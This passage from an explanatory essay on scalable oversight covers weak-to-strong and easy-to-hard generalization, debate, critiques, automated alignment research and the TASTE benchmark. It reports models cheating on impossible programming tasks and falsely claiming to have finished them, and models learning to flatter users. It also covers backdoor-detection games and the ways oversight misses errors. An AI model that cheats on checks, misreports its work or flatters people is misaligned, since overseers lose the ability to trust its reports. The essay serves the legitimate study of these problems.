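To find those errors too, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data and 64 to 66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. Like the models it checks, the detector works best on the kinds of claim for which people have already supplied answers.

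The money is probably better spent checking random examples from every topic, including those on which the models are confident and agree. That is how Hakimi and colleagues found the border-control problem. They used an algorithm to group the comments into 22 topics and compared the model's labels with people's in each. Fifty human labels per topic would cost about $92 in total. That would easily reveal a 49-point gap and might reveal a 16-point one. This works only if a topic is fairly uniform. In the earlier example with 20 polite threats among 720 polite comments, a random 50 would include only one or two threats.

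The audit also needs people who can agree on the right label. On the most contested topics in the TikTok study, two annotators gave the same answer only 56 to 69% of the time.

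## Can training on cases people can judge carry over to cases they cannot?

Training on easier cases can carry over to harder ones when the model already has most of the ability it needs and the easier cases clearly show the right rule. It's much less certain that this works for cases people can't judge, where it is most needed, because checking the results takes the judgement they lack.

Some work is too long, technical or open-ended for people to grade reliably, and a bigger budget doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each reviewer of a certain kind of legal argument is right 60% of the time, and reviewers err independently. A majority vote of 11 reviewers is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. But if the arguments contain a flaw that misleads most reviewers, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 reviewers is right about 2% of the time, even though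 it costs $40,400 at $400 per review and the resulting label looks very trustworthy.

Developers can respond by training on cases that people can judge and relying on transfer, or by helping people to judge the harder cases.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied transfer in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

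1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

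If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is $(72-60)/(90-60)$, or 40%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its teacher, and 100% if it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

Students usually beat their teachers. On language tasks, when the difference in size between the two models was largest, students recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to favor the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. But students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

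A student can beat its teacher because it doesn't have to learn the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a weak teacher labels 80% of comments correctly. If its mistakes are scattered at random, most labels are right for every kind of comment, and a student that learns the general pattern can get almost everything right. Now suppose the teacher is always right except about polite threats, which make up 20% of the comments and which it always labels harmless. These mistakes form a pattern, so the student can learn them and also score 80%. With a ceiling of 100%, PGR is close to 100% in the first case and zero in the second, although the two teachers are equally accurate.

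Blind spots are systematic errors, so they resemble the second case. Relying more on the student's own predictions might help if the student can already recognize a threat. It could also make the student more confident in a mistake it shares with the teacher.

Burns and colleagues pointed out that their setup may be easier than the real problem in some respects. A future model may easily imitate human errors because it was trained on so much human writing, whereas a large model has no special training in imitating a small one. The pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing the test tasks correctly.

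More recent work shows that a method's PGR can vary widely between tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude agents invent training methods and scored them by PGR. Human researchers had reached 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on new programming problems. Wen and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems.

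Computing PGR also requires correct labels for the test and the strong ceiling, so researchers can measure it only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Weak-to-strong training uses unreliable labels on the target task, while easy-to-hard training uses reliable labels on easier examples. Easy-to-hard training is closer to the choice a developer faces, since ordinary annotators can grade answers to school science questions but not a research paper.

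Hase, Bansal and colleagues found strong transfer from easy questions to hard ones in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They used open models with up to 70 billion parameters and questions ranging from third-grade science to university level. Training on easy questions usually improved performance on hard questions 70 to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. Since hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes, a developer on a fixed budget may do better with easy ones.

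The likely explanation is that the models had learned most of the science in pretraining, and a few thousand labels only trained them to use it in answering questions. Third-grade questions can train that skill as well as university ones, but they can't supply chemistry the model hasn't already learned.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, relied on judging a solution often being easier than finding one. They trained a reward model on human judgements of the steps in solutions to easier competition mathematics problems, then used it to pick the best of many attempts at problems of all levels. A model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% right on a standard test by choosing from 1,024 attempts at each problem, without human supervision on the hard problems.

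Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models performed on them, instead of by how hard people find them. Training on easy questions didn't bring consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty, and neither did training on hard ones. The different ranking may explain part of the disagreement with the 2024 work. A university question about a famous experiment is hard for most people but easy for a model that has read about the experiment many times. If a model trained on school questions answers it correctly, that doesn't show that the model can handle questions that are hard for models.

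Cases also differ in ways other than difficulty. Claude 4's chat training didn't carry over well to agent tasks, even though declining to blackmail an engineer is no harder intellectually than declining to help a user do so. A developer relying on transfer therefore has to check whether the easy cases contain the distinction that matters. If the honest answer also pleases the user in every easy case, adding more such cases won't teach a model what to do when honesty and pleasing the user conflict. Training on written principles is another attempt to get transfer, using reasons in place of more cases.

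### Helping people to judge

Scalable oversight means supervising work that people can't easily judge alone. The main methods split the work into parts, have a model criticise it, or have two models argue about it.

Splitting a task works when its parts are easier to judge than the whole. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by having it summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, until one summary remained. People could judge each step from a few pages without reading the book. Splitting also limits the damage from small error rates. A worker who gets 99.9% of steps right has only a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake, but that chance is much higher if someone checks every step.

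Meyerson and colleagues took splitting a task into small steps to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to separate calls of a language model, which voted on the answer, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. Every move in this puzzle has a definite right answer that depends only on the current position. People can't judge a legal strategy or a novel one piece at a time in the same way, because a chapter that is good by itself may not suit the rest of the book.

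Critiques are useful because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. A reviewer may miss an error in 2,000 lines of code but recognise it immediately when a model points to line 1,340. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that trainers preferred a model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from an automated code reviewer.

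That figure suggests that the comments are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. A critic can also invent flaws, and a person who couldn't judge the code alone may not be able to tell whether they are real. The critic also has blind spots, and it will often share them with the model that wrote the code.

In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges who wins. The judge may have to check very little. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is wrong, the opposing model can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, training models to win debates should make them more honest.

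In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, about which many of them already had strong opinions. Judges who read a debate between two AI advisers were about 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser. Such tests use questions with known answers and debaters that aren't far more capable than the judges.

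*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows, using language models on both sides of four games. It measured the gap with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten times as often as they lose. At a 400-point gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% when it had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The success rate fell further against stronger models.

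Another weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument so complicated that the honest debater knows it's wrong but can't find the faulty step. Without that step, the ten rounds can't settle the debate. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate to deal with such arguments and proved that it works under certain conditions. One is roughly that the true answer doesn't depend on very small differences in the probabilities of the individual steps.

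### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Several developers hope that AI agents will do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that neither transfer nor assisted judgement is ready for this use, and that automating the research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

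They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what a bus looks like, but anyone can say whether a photograph contains one. Fuzzy tasks are difficult to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, because a person's approval then doesn't mean the work is correct.

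Safety research depends on at least two such tasks. A developer can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The first task is to judge what the results imply about the real model. The second is to combine many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

Results are hard to combine because their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone reads the papers, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 20% chance if it's dangerous. If all ten papers are reassuring and independent, the chance that the model is dangerous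 is about one in a million. If they share a mistaken assumption, the chance could be much higher.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is false, the papers would be just as reassuring about a dangerous model as about a safe one. After ten reassuring papers, the chance that the model is dangerous is then about one in 11, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would barely change it. The uncertainty stated in each paper could be accurate and the overall estimate could still be wrong by a factor of nearly 100,000.

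People make both kinds of mistake as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to have errors that are harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
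- Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more closely related than those of separate people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between results.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be impossible for people to follow.

The first reason is the same selection effect that makes a reward model's rare overratings matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training that removes those 80 makes the reports much better, but reviewers will catch none of the remaining 20 and may well conclude that the reports have no errors.

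Agents already make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Researchers caught these errors because they knew the tasks were impossible. The results are a good reason to expect undetected errors elsewhere, but they don't show how common those errors are.

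The usual answer is that science corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments eventually proved them wrong. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such correction takes repeated failures, and that one failure may be too many if it means releasing a dangerous system.

They think relying on transfer here is circular. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent learns to predict a bad measure, and nobody can check whether its training carried over to designing better tests without already being able to judge those tests. Splitting the work into smaller questions still requires judgement. Experts can disagree about how relevant an experiment is to a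 particular model, even though that is a smaller question than whether the model is safe. Debate, in its usual form, breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so it has no good way to combine uncertain results whose errors are related.

The paper makes a stronger case that undetected errors are likely than it does about how bad they would be. It includes no experiment comparing human and AI research, and some of its five reasons could matter less in practice. For example, a developer can have unfamiliar models look for errors, and those models may spot strange mistakes more easily than people do. The paper suggests a sensible test, in which researchers give non-experts AI help on tasks that experts can judge and see whether the non-experts reach the experts' answers.

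### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do on one of these difficult tasks, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. It also shows how expensive a trustworthy label can be when experts disagree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured quality by how often researchers from the other pair preferred the same proposal.

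Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement fell slightly, to 49%, but agreement where a researcher reported strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. That rise could be luck, since each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons. Most of the gain from 53% to 68% seems to come from discarding the less confident judgements.

The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time. At $90 an hour, that comes to $8,100, or $88 for each usable pair, compared with $1.30 for an ordinary comparison of chatbot answers. The labels cover only the pairs on which one proposal seemed clearly better. On the rest, other experts were about as likely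 to contradict a researcher's scores as to confirm them.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst scored about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of around 10 points. If 19 people guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average, so the top score by itself is weak evidence that any model has this skill.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%, which is hard to attribute to luck. This implies that it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Removing the question raised their scores on those same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, so this focus explains some of the failure.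 Changing the order of the proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The scores below 50% might be noise, since the number of pairs was small. If they aren't, the models with those scores can tell the proposals apart but prefer the ones that experts like less.

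The comparison with people isn't quite fair because, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it's more accurate to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long to form a considered opinion. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

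Tests of research judgement are easier to build when results can show whether a judgement was right. In the same discussion, one of the benchmark's creators expected developers to train models against such tests and models to get much better at them, but was unsure whether the skill would carry over to research that is hard to check. The creator argued that transfer from one hard-to-check benchmark to others is probably difficult too, because otherwise models would already be much stronger.

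Models' judgements are often too lenient as well as inaccurate. In another test, 12 leading models judged whether machine-learning proposals were sound, and on average they approved 74% of the weak ones. A harsher prompt reduced that to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the strong ones. The prompt mostly affected how many proposals the models approved. A developer who used these judgements as training labels could therefore choose a prompt that wrongly approves many weak proposals or one that wrongly rejects many strong ones.

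### Wrong labels on familiar cases

Some alignment researchers think coverage is the wrong thing to worry about, because trainers often reward the wrong behaviour even in situations they know well. For example, people comparing answers to "Is my business plan any good?" may prefer the flattering one. Such questions are common and cheap to label, and the developer may have thousands of examples. A model that learns from them to flatter people has generalised correctly, and extending the same supervision to more situations would teach it to flatter in those too.

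They add that a model is less likely to correct mistakes in its values than mistakes in its abilities. If an agent has learned a bad rule for calculating loads, its simulated bridge falls down and it has a reason to look for the error. If it has learned to make people dependent on it, it sees no comparable failure. It may notice the tendency, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. Success at transferring mathematical ability from easy problems to hard ones is therefore poor evidence that good conduct will transfer too.

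The experiments on Claude 4 give this objection some support. Demonstrations that almost exactly matched the target situation helped little until the researchers improved the answers, and the advice conversations lost nearly all their benefit without the final rewrite. In both cases, the content of the answers mattered more than whether the training data covered the situation.

But the same experiments support the best reply, that people can repair bad labels on familiar cases fairly cheaply once they look for them. Claude improved its advice by rereading each conversation alongside a written principle, so nobody had to buy thousands of new expert judgements. Clearer questions likewise improved GPT-5.2's labels in the German TikTok study. When a case is missing from the data, though, there is no label to reread. Adding tools and longer system prompts to Claude's chat training also helped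 a little, so coverage had an effect of its own.

A developer can test whether flawed labels or missing coverage is the bigger problem by having people rejudge a random sample of familiar cases with more time, written principles and critiques from a model. At $270 each, 200 cases would cost $54,000. If the careful judgements often contradict the original ones, buying more labels of the original kind would spread the error. If they mostly agree and the model still fails on unfamiliar cases, missing coverage is the more likely cause.

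The reply is weakest for work that people can't judge even with help. The careful judgements of such work may repeat the original mistake, so the test could show perfect agreement even if every label is wrong.
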